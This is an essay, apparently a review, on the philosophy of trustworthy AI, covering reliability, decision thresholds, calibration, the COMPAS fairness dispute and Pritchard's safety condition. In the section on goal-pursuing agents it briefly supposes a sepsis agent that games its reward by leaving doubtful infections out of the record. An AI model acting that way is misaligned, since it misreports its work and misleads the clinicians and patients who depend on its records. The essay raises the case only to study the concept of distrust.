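Simion and Kelp think sceptics have picked theories of trust modelled too closely on human psychology. Their own theory ties trustworthiness to a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they argue that an artefact can have obligations because it has a function. It gets one function from its designer's intentions and can get another from its history. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because past hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and explains why hearts still exist. Where the two functions conflict, the historical one takes priority.

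Simion and Kelp developed their theory partly because Hawley's, which requires no particular motive, fails for machines. Suppose an AI system is committed to doing whatever its designers intended, and the designers of a cancer detector forgot to make it recognise the most common kind of tumour. The detector would still keep all its commitments, so Hawley's theory would wrongly count it as trustworthy as a good detector. On Simion and Kelp's theory it is less trustworthy, because people keep making cancer detectors to find tumours.

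On this theory, the sepsis system could meet its maker's specification and still be untrustworthy. Suppose the maker designs it to send an alert only after a patient's blood pressure has collapsed, and it does so without fail. Hospitals value such systems for catching infections early, so this one does not do what it ought to do.

A system's history can also give the wrong answer about its function. A hospital may keep a warning system because it came free with the record software or because an insurer insists on one. If such systems survive for these reasons, their function is to come bundled with other software or to satisfy insurers, and a system that never caught an infection could meet its obligations. *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, a short critical note, accepts that the theory explains cancer detectors well, since their function is to represent something correctly, but argues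 that it would count too many systems of other kinds as untrustworthy. That objection seems not to apply to a sepsis score, which represents a risk, but it may apply to an instruction to climb.

A sceptic will also ask in what sense a machine has an *obligation*. A faulty detector seems to harm people without wronging them, just as a failing heart does. Simion and Kelp could accept this, since they never claimed that a machine can wrong anyone. They quote Simon Blackburn's remark that we are often content to trust without knowing much about the psychology of the one we trust. On their view, a machine's lack of a mind does not show that it cannot deserve trust.

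### A separate notion for machines

Zanotti and colleagues agree with the sceptics that AI systems have no goodwill, but they deny that it matters. They treat trust in people and trust in AI as two notions with a common core. In both cases, reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and the person who trusts is vulnerable and wants further assurance. They say this assurance comes from motives and moral obligations between people, and from features such as fairness, transparency, and respect for the user's freedom to decide in the case of AI.

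Their main example is software that detects skin cancer from images. Some of these programs matched or beat dermatologists in tests, but several did markedly worse on dark skin. A doctor who knew only a program's overall accuracy would have good evidence that it was reliable, yet would still be using an unfair tool. The sceptic replies that such a program is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and that describing the problem doesn't require a second concept.

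A better example for the second notion would be a sepsis system that is equally accurate for every group of patients while its maker sells their records. The system is reliable, but most patients would want to know about the sale before calling it trustworthy. If so, "trustworthy" covers something that "reliable" leaves out. The sceptic must then argue that the fault lies entirely with the maker, which is convincing here but less so when the fault is part of how the system works, as when it hides from the doctor that she may override it.

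Zanotti and colleagues reserve their notion for AI, excluding lifts and thermostats, because AI systems act with a good deal of autonomy, often opaquely, in settings where mistakes can kill people. By that standard TCAS II would probably not qualify, because it follows written rules, even though hundreds of people may depend on a single advisory. They also decline to simply add ethical requirements to the notion of reliance, because they think trust involves risk and vulnerability, which reliance does not capture. But reliance can involve both, as when a skydiver relies on a parachute.

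### Trust as a measure of reliance

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, answered Hatherley by adapting Taddeo's idea that trust is reliance with little monitoring. Ferrario has since developed this into a fuller account in which a person can trust a system more or less. In one example, Bob, a lung specialist, uses an AI system to judge whether chest X-rays show COVID-19. He follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, as successfully as his colleagues do. But Bob keeps rereading the documentation, interrupts other doctors on their rounds for second opinions, and has a data engineer build him a special interface to inspect the model. He relies on the system as appropriately as his colleagues do but spends much more time and effort doing so, and to that extent he trusts it less.

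The amount of trust also depends on how much the user expects to gain, and users expect to gain more as their confidence in the system grows. So Bob's trust can increase even if his hospital's rules require him to keep making the same checks. Ferrario thinks reliance on AI should be appropriate, efficient and based on what the system can do. A system's trustworthiness consists of the capabilities that give people reason to rely on it with little checking, such as accuracy, robustness and transparency.

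On a hospital ward, researchers could measure trust as unmonitored reliance by recording how often doctors open the patient's chart after an alert and how long they spend on it, then comparing the results with the system's accuracy. On this account, a doctor who hardly checks anything trusts the system a great deal, whether or not it deserves that trust. Ferrario also asks whether the system's real capabilities cause the trust, so he can criticise a doctor who has stopped checking because they are tired, a criticism that the idea of unmonitored reliance alone doesn't support.

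The account counts too much as trust. On this account, Hatherley's burglar trusts the homeowner more once he is sure of her habits and stops watching her house. Ferrario would have to accept this, since he holds that all reliance involves some trust. This may not matter for his purpose, which is to study how people use machines. But how much checking the patient and the burglar each do does not show whether the patient has lost something that the burglar never had.

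### Reliability without trust

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) side with the sceptics and add that nobody should regret the conclusion. They discuss the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which advises American child welfare workers. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, the tool combines hundreds of data points into a score for how likely welfare services are to become involved with the family in the long run. A high enough score makes an investigation compulsory. Below that level, a human screener decides whether to investigate, often with information that the tool lacks, for example that two parents in a custody battle keep reporting each other.

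Dorsch and Deroy imagine replacing a tool that predicts neglect with a perfectly moral person. The screener would still need to know whether this person's estimate was right, because good character does not make anyone better at predicting neglect. Dorsch and Deroy think moral trustworthiness is most useful when there is no track record. Someone who lets her partner cut her hair for the first time can't know whether he is any good at it, but she knows he will be careful because he cares how she will feel. Developers can test a trained model on cases where the right answer is known, so users do not have to rely on its character.

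They would have the system report each score with a measure of its reliability. A doctor using a sepsis system, for example, would learn that a patient's risk is high and how much to trust that result. They mistakenly treat a common measure called the F1 score as the system's confidence in its result. The F1 score summarizes performance over a whole set of test cases, so it gives a doctor no information about an individual patient. For that she needs a probability for that patient's case, which they also mention.

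Their argument works best where there is a long record of cases with known outcomes. It is weaker in the courtroom, where nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned, and weaker still for a language model answering a question nobody has asked before. In such cases the user is in much the same position as the person having her hair cut, but has no partner's character to rely on.

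Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, also answers Hatherley by asking what has been lost. He compares criticising medical AI for not being trustworthy to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. He argues that if an algorithm consistently does better than doctors, all things considered, they should follow it, and that the philosophy of trust gives them no reason not to. Mainz is right about what doctors should do at the bedside, but a patient cannot learn from the algorithm's results who will put things right if it fails, which was part of Hatherley's concern.

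### What official lists mean by trustworthy

Officials use "trustworthy" in a broader and looser sense than any of these philosophers. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which start from the idea that a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can find out what the system is for and how it reaches its results. Zanotti and colleagues list the seven requirements that the guidelines derive from these principles. People should supervise the system and stay in control of it. The system should be technically robust, which includes being accurate and hard to attack. It should also protect personal data, be open about how it works, treat everyone fairly, and benefit society and the environment.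 Finally, someone must be accountable for it.

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a trustworthy AI system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics, whereas the European list includes accuracy only as one part of technical robustness. The European list, unlike NIST's, also has separate headings for human oversight and for effects on society and the environment.

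The main objection to lists of requirements for trustworthy AI is that they mix properties of a system with duties of the people around it. Engineers can make a sepsis alert system robust and test whether it misses more infections in one group of patients than in another. They cannot build in accountability, because that requires a named person or company to answer for mistakes. Human oversight depends on whether the ward has enough staff to look at the alerts. The same software could therefore meet the requirements in a well-run hospital and fail them in an understaffed one, although "trustworthy AI" sounds like a description of the software alone.

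As Ryan notes, the expert group wanted trustworthiness from designers, from the organisations that use AI, from the wider arrangements around a system, and from the technology itself. Ryan objects only to including the technology. Everett and colleagues make the related point that building trustworthiness into a system does not guarantee that people will trust it. Engineers can make a system safe, but they cannot make people see it as safe, and people often judge from superficial cues.

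Simion and Kelp object that the lists give no reason for what they include. A list might happen to pick out the right systems, but without a rationale nobody could tell whether transparency belongs on it, or how to treat a new kind of system that its writers did not foresee. On their own theory, a property belongs on the list if the system needs it to fulfil its function. They think a credit-scoring system should be able to explain its decisions, because a rejected applicant needs to know how to improve his score, whereas a diagnostic system may not need to give patients an explanation they could not follow.

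In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU's AI law in effect treats a system as trustworthy when experts judge its risks acceptable, although acceptable risk and trustworthiness are different things. A regulator might reasonably accept a sepsis detection system that misses a third of cases if wards without one miss half. That judgement concerns hospitals in general. A doctor who knows only that the system is officially approved may take the absence of an alert as a sign that her patient is well, which she should not do when the system misses a third of cases. Patients who had no part in deciding which risks were acceptable may also have good reason not to trust it.

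Better drafting may not remove the disagreement. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among heads of research institutes at George Washington University, finds four outlooks behind the phrase "trustworthy AI". Some people regard trust as something to measure, some regard it as a social relationship, some look first at who holds power over whom, and some think of ordinary practical checking. An engineer who publishes error rates may therefore leave a defendants' rights group unsatisfied, because the group wanted to know who chose the tool and who can stop its use.

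### Trust in the institutions behind a system

If people do much of what the lists demand, perhaps we should trust people rather than the systems. Al recommends trusting developers and the institutions that use their systems, since they can respond to trust and to blame. For example, complaining to Google might improve the routes Google Maps suggests, but complaining to the app will not. Ryan agrees, and Hatherley in effect does too when he says that after a fatal misdiagnosis we would look to the designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital.

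Jeff Buechner and Tavani argue that we trust networks in which people, organisations and artificial agents all take part. They draw on Margaret Urban Walker's idea of a default trust that we extend, usually without thinking about it, to whole settings such as a city or an airline. A passenger who gets bad service can resent the airline without resenting any particular employee. Ryan replies that if trust is directed at the airline as a whole, it isn't directed at each part, so the example doesn't show that we trust its software. He says that users of an online auction rely on the website to work and trust the company to deal with fraud.

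Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, take a position between the two. They accept that in law an instrument cannot possess trust, but they extend the vocabulary to technology by analogy because it has stuck. They hold that trustworthiness belongs to a network of relations in which people still have a fundamental part, and never to the artefact alone. This would explain why the sepsis software could deserve trust in one hospital but not in another where nobody checks whether it still works.

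The network view describes the professions well. An airline pilot cannot inspect the logic of TCAS II in the seconds she has. She doesn't need to, because regulators have approved it, engineers maintain it, and EUROCONTROL collected and published incidents in which crews responded badly to advisories. She has reason to believe that other people will find faults and tell her. A doctor depends on the maker to report known failures, on the hospital to choose a sensible threshold for alerts, and on a colleague to notice if the system gets worse. A defendant depends on the county officials who turned the score into a recommendation. He has much less reason for confidence, since he did not choose them and cannot easily learn how well their table works.

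This kind of trust has limits. A conscientious hospital can unknowingly buy a bad system, so an institution's good character doesn't prove that a particular alert is right. The maker and the hospital may also each assume that the other has tested the software on the hospital's patients, which could leave those patients unprotected even if both are honest and competent. A network deserves trust only if someone in it is responsible for checking that the others have done their work.

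### AI agents that pursue goals

The sceptical argument dates from a time when most AI did one narrow task. In 2020, Ryan limited his claims to such systems and set general AI aside as speculative. Developers now build AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of steps they choose themselves. A hospital might ask one to manage a ward's sepsis checks by reading records, requesting blood tests and messaging doctors. Such an agent is less like a thermometer than a sepsis score is, so each part of the sceptical argument needs another look.

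The claim that trust makes no difference to a machine is the most open to challenge. A language model's reply depends on what the user writes, so a message saying that a life is at stake may well change it. Developers could also train an agent to take more care when someone says they are counting on it. Al could reply that a lift also responds to a button, whereas a trustworthy person treats another's dependence as a reason to act. The dispute then depends on whether an AI agent acts for reasons at all.

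Dorsch and Deroy count a system as an agent in a minimal sense if it can select among many inputs and many possible responses, which the child welfare tool already does. But they think a trustworthy agent must do the right thing for the right reasons, which takes more than obeying rules. Following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, they say that someone follows a moral norm only by feeling its pull or by understanding it as a norm, and that present AI does neither. Pritchard doubts that agents could ever be trustworthy informants, because people usually describe them as an extension of the language models he has already ruled out, but he leaves the question open. Zanotti and colleagues call machines with consciousness and free will a conjecture and consider only existing systems.

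A chess program pursues checkmate without caring about anybody, so pursuing goals does not supply what these writers say is missing. But it does create a new difficulty for the sceptics. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that if only beings with minds can be trusted, our ability to *distrust* machines shrinks too. Suppose a hospital rewards its sepsis agent for keeping recorded infections low, and the agent learns to leave doubtful cases out of the record. It is working efficiently towards its goal, so "unreliable" seems the wrong complaint, and a doctor who found out would naturally say that she no longer trusted it. A sceptic can reply that she should distrust the managers who set the goal. But if the agent learned to do this in training, and nobody intended it or knew of it, there may be no person whose motives she could sensibly distrust.

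### What turns on the dispute

The debate over whether an AI system can be trustworthy makes almost no difference to a doctor deciding whether to act on an alert. Nobody in the debate thinks a system that often fails at its task could be trustworthy, so she needs evidence of its accuracy whichever side is right. The debate matters more for what she expects of the system in situations the evidence doesn't cover. If she believes a colleague means well, she can assume he will speak up about a problem he sees outside his own job, but a sepsis score won't alert her to a broken hip. If she calls both trustworthy, she may forget this difference.

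The disagreement also affects what a hospital can honestly promise. If Ryan is right, a hospital that advertises trustworthy AI misleads its patients, however good the software is, and should instead advertise reliable software and staff who answer for its use. If Zanotti and colleagues are right, the advertisement makes a claim that can be true or false, and patients may ask about privacy and fairness as well as error rates. Dorsch and Deroy suggest using "trustworthy" only where "reliable" would leave something out, a rule that would suit either side. A hospital that followed it would have to explain what "reliable" left out.

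## How reliable a system must be when errors are costly

Both sides of the dispute over trustworthy AI agree that a system must at least be reliable. How reliable it must be depends on how much harm its mistakes cause, which a single accuracy figure doesn't measure. Suppose one patient in a hundred on a ward is developing sepsis. A warning program that never raised an alert would be correct for 99% of patients but would miss every case of sepsis.

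Testers therefore count two kinds of error separately. A *false positive* is an alert for a patient who is well, and a *false negative* is no alert for a patient who is ill. A system's *sensitivity* is the share of ill patients it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of well patients for whom it raises no alert. Because the silent program never raises an alert, its specificity is 100% and its sensitivity is zero.

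Researchers often combine a system's rates of missed cases and false alarms into one number, the AUROC. This is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) warns that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because the measure ignores how harmful each kind of error is. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps a surgeon choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the women would still be in the same order of risk. But the model would then put every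 woman's risk at 1% or less, and a surgeon who believed it would not offer advanced surgery to any of them.

### The action threshold

A doctor suspects sepsis in a patient, has no time for another test, and must decide whether to give antibiotics. Let *p* be the probability that he has sepsis. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when action is needed, meaning how much better a patient with sepsis does with the drug than without it. Let *H* be the harm of acting needlessly, meaning how much worse a patient without sepsis does because of the drug. If she treats many patients like this one, she gains p × B per patient on average and loses (1 − p) × H. Treatment is worthwhile when the gain is larger than the loss:

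p × B > (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives the *action threshold*. She should treat when

p > H / (H + B)

Only the ratio of H to B matters, so she can set H at 1 and ask how many needless treatments would be as bad as one missed case. If the answer is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. On average, one in 21 patients at that risk has sepsis and gains 20, while the other 20 lose 1 each, so treating them all neither helps nor harms overall. Above the threshold, she should give the drug even to patients who probably do not have sepsis, such as one with a 10% risk.

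Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They also covered the case where the doctor has time for a test. She withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats at once if it is above a higher one, and tests if it is in between.

H and B are judgements, and people differ about them. Van Calster and colleagues report that a threshold of 10% is common for advanced ovarian surgery, which means accepting up to nine needless operations for each one that is needed. Clinicians surveyed in several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. Patients differ too. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, which means he counts a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.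 *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) includes the patient's preferences in the formula by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight the patient gives it. If a patient with suspected sepsis minds the side effects twice as much as his doctor assumed, his threshold rises from 4.8% to about 9%, so two patients with the same 7% risk could reasonably make different choices.

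The formula also explains why pilots must follow collision advisories that usually turn out to be unnecessary. If a collision is a million times worse than a needless climb, a crew should climb whenever the risk of collision is above about one in a million, provided the climb itself is safe.

The threshold works only where a probability leads to a definite action. Most of what doctors now ask language models to do is not of this kind. When a model summarises a patient's history, for example, there is no single probability to compare with the threshold. Where the threshold does not apply, *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends other measures, such as expert review and whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence.

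### Calibrated scores

The threshold is only useful if the probability is right. A score is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens, so that about one in ten patients scored at 10% turn out to be ill. Suppose a badly calibrated system gives a risk of 3% to a group of 100 patients, 10 of whom have sepsis. A doctor with a threshold of 4.8% will leave them all untreated. On her scale, where a needless course of antibiotics does 1 unit of harm, treating everyone would have gained 200 for the 10 with sepsis and lost 90 for the other 90. By following the score, she gives up a net benefit of 110.

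Poor calibration doesn't always cause harm. If the system had given the same patients a risk of 6%, it would still have been wrong, but the doctor would have treated them, as she would have at their true risk of 10%. The error does harm when it puts patients on the wrong side of the treatment threshold.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows how a hospital can look for this kind of error. If the share of patients scored above the threshold who prove to be ill is lower than the threshold, the hospital would do better to treat nobody than to follow the score. If the share of patients scored below the threshold who prove to be ill is higher than the threshold, it would do better to treat everyone. A system that underestimates risk can fail in the second way because it leaves too many ill people in the untreated group.

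### Base rates and false alarms

The *base rate* is how common a condition is among the people a system assesses. Suppose a sepsis system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity assesses 10,000 patients, of whom 1% have sepsis. It raises an alert for 90 of the 100 patients with sepsis, and for 10% of the 9,900 without it, which is 990 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, or about 8%, are true. This share is the *positive predictive value*, or PPV. A doctor who has heard that the system is 90% accurate may easily think that a patient with an alert has a 90% chance of sepsis.

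An alarm that is wrong 11 times out of 12 can still be useful, here because its PPV of 8% is above the doctor's threshold of 4.8%. Hoessly proves that acting on the alerts is better than acting on none exactly when the PPV is higher than the threshold. With the same values as before, treating everyone with an alert gains 1,800 and loses 990, while treating all 10,000 patients would gain 2,000 and lose 9,900. The patients without an alert have a risk of about 0.1%, so it is right not to treat them.

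Now suppose the hospital installs the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on a ward where only one patient in 1,000 has sepsis. Out of 10,000 patients, it raises 9 true alerts and 999 false ones, so fewer than 1% are true. Treating everyone with an alert now produces a benefit of 180 and a harm of 999, so the hospital would do better to switch the system off on this ward.

In practice a doctor would usually examine the patient before giving any drug. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of her time instead of leading to a needless course of antibiotics, so it does less harm and the threshold falls. The system might be worth having even on the second ward, although staff who see a hundred false alarms for every true one may start ignoring the alarms.

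### The dispute over COMPAS

Base rates can also differ between groups of people who face the same system, and people who agree on the data can then disagree about whether the system is equally reliable for both groups. The best-known case is COMPAS, a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. It rates a defendant's risk of a new offence from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 as low. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years, treating any score above 4 as a prediction of rearrest.

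| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not rearrested, share scored above 4 (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share scored 4 or below (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored above 4, share rearrested (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, because those who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe replied that the label meant much the same for both, since about six in ten of those given it in each group were rearrested. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, came to a similar conclusion for each level of risk. Among those with low scores, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants were rearrested. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores,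 and 73% and 75% for high scores.

Flores and colleagues also criticised ProPublica for studying defendants awaiting trial, when Northpointe had developed these scales for people on probation or parole. That is a fair criticism, though it applies equally to Broward County, which was using the scales on those defendants. Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. But ProPublica had tried counting only the high scores, and the gap grew, with black defendants three times as likely to be wrongly rated high risk. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its data, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the PPV but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

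Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both sides could be right. For any yes-or-no prediction,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of positive predictions that are true. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 for each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, but 50% of one group and 30% of the other will be rearrested. In the group with the higher base rate, 500 people will be rearrested, and the tool flags 350 of them. Because those 350 are 60% of everyone flagged, the tool also flags about 233 of the 500 people who will not be rearrested, a false positive rate of 47%. In the other group, the tool flags 210 of the 300 people who will be rearrested and 140 of the 700 who will not, a false positive rate of 20%.

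Even if nobody treats the groups differently, this gap follows from the difference in base rates, which were 51% for black and 39% for white defendants in the Broward data. Unless the predictions are perfect, a tool with the same PPV for both groups must have different false positive rates, different false negative rates, or both. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who predicts by instinct.

A court could still choose which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculates that to equalise the false positive rates while keeping the PPV equal, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the black defendants who are later rearrested, up from 28%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPV differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. But then two defendants with the same score could receive different labels because of their race, which many people would also call unfair.

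### What a judge can take from the score

A judge needs to know how often people with a defendant's risk score are rearrested. For COMPAS scores, that rate was about the same for black and white defendants but differed between men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high risk were rearrested within two years, compared with 47.5% of women, so a judge who interpreted the rating the same way for everyone would overestimate women's risk of rearrest.

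The false positive rates matter more to those who decide what a high score leads to. Chouldechova shows that if a high score brings a longer penalty, then among people who would not have been rearrested, those in the group with the higher false positive rate serve more time on average. If the penalty is a year for a high score and nothing for a low one, rates of 47% and 20% produce a difference of a little over three months. If a high score leads instead to help, such as treatment or a lift to court, that group gets more help. A court can therefore reduce the harm of false positives by changing how it responds to a high score, without changing the score.

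Like the PSA's new-arrest score, all these figures count arrests rather than offences. Chouldechova cites FBI data showing that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If the police are more likely to catch black offenders than white offenders, the difference in base rates partly reflects policing. A score could then be well calibrated for arrests and still exaggerate how much more often one group offends.

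The judge also needs a threshold of risk above which to detain a defendant. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive, which would put the threshold between 28% and about 6%. But even among defendants with low COMPAS scores, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants were rearrested, so a judge who used these estimates would have to jail nearly everyone. Either the estimates understate the harm of jailing a person who would have done nothing, or arrest for any offence, however minor, is the wrong thing to predict. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer would put the threshold at 91%. He was writing about guilt, not the risk of future crime, but the gap between 6% and 91% shows how much the threshold depends on a moral choice. Data about defendants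 cannot settle that choice or determine which group should bear more of the errors. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

### Why an average says little about an unusual case

Separate figures for men and women, or for black and white defendants, are still averages over large groups. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance how a treatment will affect a particular patient, so doctors have to use data from groups. But it is hard to know which group a patient belongs to.

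Suppose a sepsis system gives each of 1,000 patients a risk of 4%, and 40 of them turn out to have sepsis. The score is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole. But 50 of the patients have had organ transplants and take drugs that can hide a fever, and 20 of the 40 cases are among them. Their real risk is 40%, while that of the other 950 is about 2%. A doctor who follows the score and treats patients only when their risk is above 4.8% will treat none of the 1,000. That is the right decision for the 950, but it leaves the transplant patients untreated even though their real risk is far above her threshold.

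Overall accuracy can hide failures on a small group of patients. If a system were wrong about all 50 transplant patients in a test on 10,000 people, its accuracy would drop by only half a percentage point. A hospital could report results for transplant patients separately, but a small group provides few cases to learn from. A system's operational domain, the conditions under which its makers designed and tested it, therefore matters as much as its test accuracy. A doctor who knows that her patient has a transplant should give less weight to a low score from the system if the test data included few people like him.

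Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a particular case. They therefore want an AI system to tell users when a question is outside the range it handles well, and what to do about it. A general disclaimer under every answer doesn't meet this requirement, because it gives a doctor no reason to worry about one patient more than another.

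### Pritchard's safety condition

Pritchard thinks a high success rate is not enough to make something trustworthy. It must also be *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have failed. Someone hanging by their hands from a penthouse balcony may well survive, but they are not safe, because they could easily fall, unlike someone watching television indoors.

In one of Pritchard's examples, a parachute opens 99% of the time, but a design flaw means that it nearly fails on every jump. Pritchard says that it is reliable, in the sense that it will probably work, but that nobody should trust it. He argues that skydivers carry a reserve so that they could not easily be left without a parachute. He makes a similar point about knowledge with a lottery ticket. If your only reason for believing that your ticket has lost is the long odds, your belief is almost certainly true, but you don't *know* that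 it has lost, since a few balls falling differently would have made it the winner. You can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers.

Pritchard applies the condition to language models. He accepts that they are generally reliable but thinks they are indifferent to truth, because they will invent a fact or a source and withdraw it as soon as the user objects. Any answer could therefore easily contain an error, and someone who believes something only because a chatbot wrote it does not know it.

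The parachute example does not show that we need safety as well as reliability, because a 1% chance of death is already far above any sensible action threshold for a weekend jump. A reserve parachute also makes the skydiver's equipment more reliable. If each parachute fails independently once in 100 jumps, both fail together once in 10,000. The near-failures are still relevant because they suggest that the success rate may not last. A parachute that barely opens in dry weather may not open at all when it is damp, even if it has opened on 99% of jumps so far.

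The lottery separates the two ideas better, because winning may well be less likely than a misprint in the newspaper. Pritchard adds that you would be appalled if a friend tore up your ticket because it had probably lost. But the action threshold can explain this too, since you gain nothing by tearing up the ticket and checking it takes almost no effort. Safety seems more useful for explaining why we hesitate to blame people on the basis of odds alone. If 99 of the 100 people in a stadium had climbed in without paying, a court would not convict any one of the 100 on that figure alone, although the conviction would very probably be correct.

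Other philosophers doubt that the safety condition can handle lottery cases. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) argues that safety theories struggle to explain why we don't know that our ticket has lost without also ruling out ordinary knowledge based on past experience, and that Pritchard's own solution fails.

### Whether fallible advisers can be safe

Human experts easily make mistakes too, as when a tired doctor misreads a decimal point in a drug dose. Pritchard replies that human errors are different, because a confused expert is at least trying to get things right. But that difference concerns why an error happens, not how easily it could happen. A careful doctor at the end of a night shift may be more likely to slip than a language model answering a routine question. If safety means that no error could easily occur, few human advisers are safe when they are that tired. If it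 allows some errors, Pritchard needs to say how many, and the condition starts to look like a demand for a higher success rate.

It makes more sense to treat safety as a matter of degree and judge it separately for each kind of question. A language model might be quite safe on the standard dose of a common drug and unsafe on the name of an obscure court case. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) turn a similar idea into a test for advice that nobody can check against a right answer. They ask a model to choose between two options, then repeat the question, reorder the options, and reword the question without changing its meaning. If the choice changes, they count the advice as unsupported. Otherwise, they vary the details of the situation to see how widely the advice holds. For six of the seven models they studied, advice that held under more of these changes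 was significantly more likely to match what people independently agreed on. The test can catch fragile advice, but it may miss a wrong dose that a model has learned and gives every time, however the doctor phrases the question.

Small risks also add up, a problem the philosopher Timothy Williamson discusses in *Probability and Danger* (2009). If a chatbot is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who asks it one question is unlikely to get a wrong answer. If a hospital's staff ask it 1,000 questions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 63%. Relying on the chatbot can therefore be reasonable for one doctor but a poor policy for the hospital, unless somebody checks for errors.

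### Whether independent checking restores safety

Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they have independent support for what it tells them. A doctor who checks the chatbot's suggested dose in a drug reference book could not easily end up with a false belief. Strictly, she now relies on the book, and the chatbot has only told her what to look up. This can still save her a lot of time, particularly if she did not know which drug to consider.

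The checks must actually be independent. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose once in 100 answers, and a check misses one error in 20. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, a wrong dose gets through once in 2,000 answers. If the check fails in exactly the cases where the chatbot does, it catches no errors. Asking the same model again, or another model trained on much the same text, may catch almost none.

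Aviation regulators have dealt with the same problem in aircraft design. According to *AC 25.1309-1* on Kris Yotam's wiki, which summarises the American guidance, a failure that could cause a catastrophe must have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may be able to cause the catastrophe. The FAA also treats several faults as one failure if nobody can show that they are independent. By that standard, a main and a reserve parachute packed by the same careless person count as one parachute. Together, the probability limit and the ban on single failures come close to what Pritchard wants, but regulators judge them by examining how the aircraft could fail, without having to decide what "easily" means.

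Judges, pilots and doctors differ in how much of a system's output they can check. A judge can find out within minutes whether a case that a chatbot cites exists. She can also check the facts behind a risk score, such as whether the defendant missed an earlier hearing, but she can't look up whether he will miss the next one. A pilot with five seconds to respond can't check anything. A doctor often could check an answer, but checking every one would take up most of the time that the system saves her. It makes sense for her to check the answers where a mistake would do the most harm, and those about patients least like the ones in the test data.

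## How a system is shown to be reliable

A doctor who checks only some of a system's answers relies for the rest on evidence that other people gathered before she used it. Developers first test the system on cases that were not used to build it. Outside researchers may then test it at other hospitals, and occasionally they run a trial comparing patients whose doctors had the system with patients whose doctors did not. After that, the hospital has to keep checking that the system works. Hospitals often skip most of these steps. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

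### Cases the system has not seen

A model can do very well on the cases it learned from by, in effect, memorising them. Developers therefore hold some cases back from training and count the model's errors only on those. This is the easiest evidence of reliability to collect, but it can easily mislead. Suppose a team tests 20 programs that guess yes or no at random on the same 100 held-out cases. The best of the 20 will typically get about 59 right, and if the team reports only that one, it will look better than chance. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a study of machine learning in aircraft, therefore want developers to carefully control any comparison of several models on the test data.

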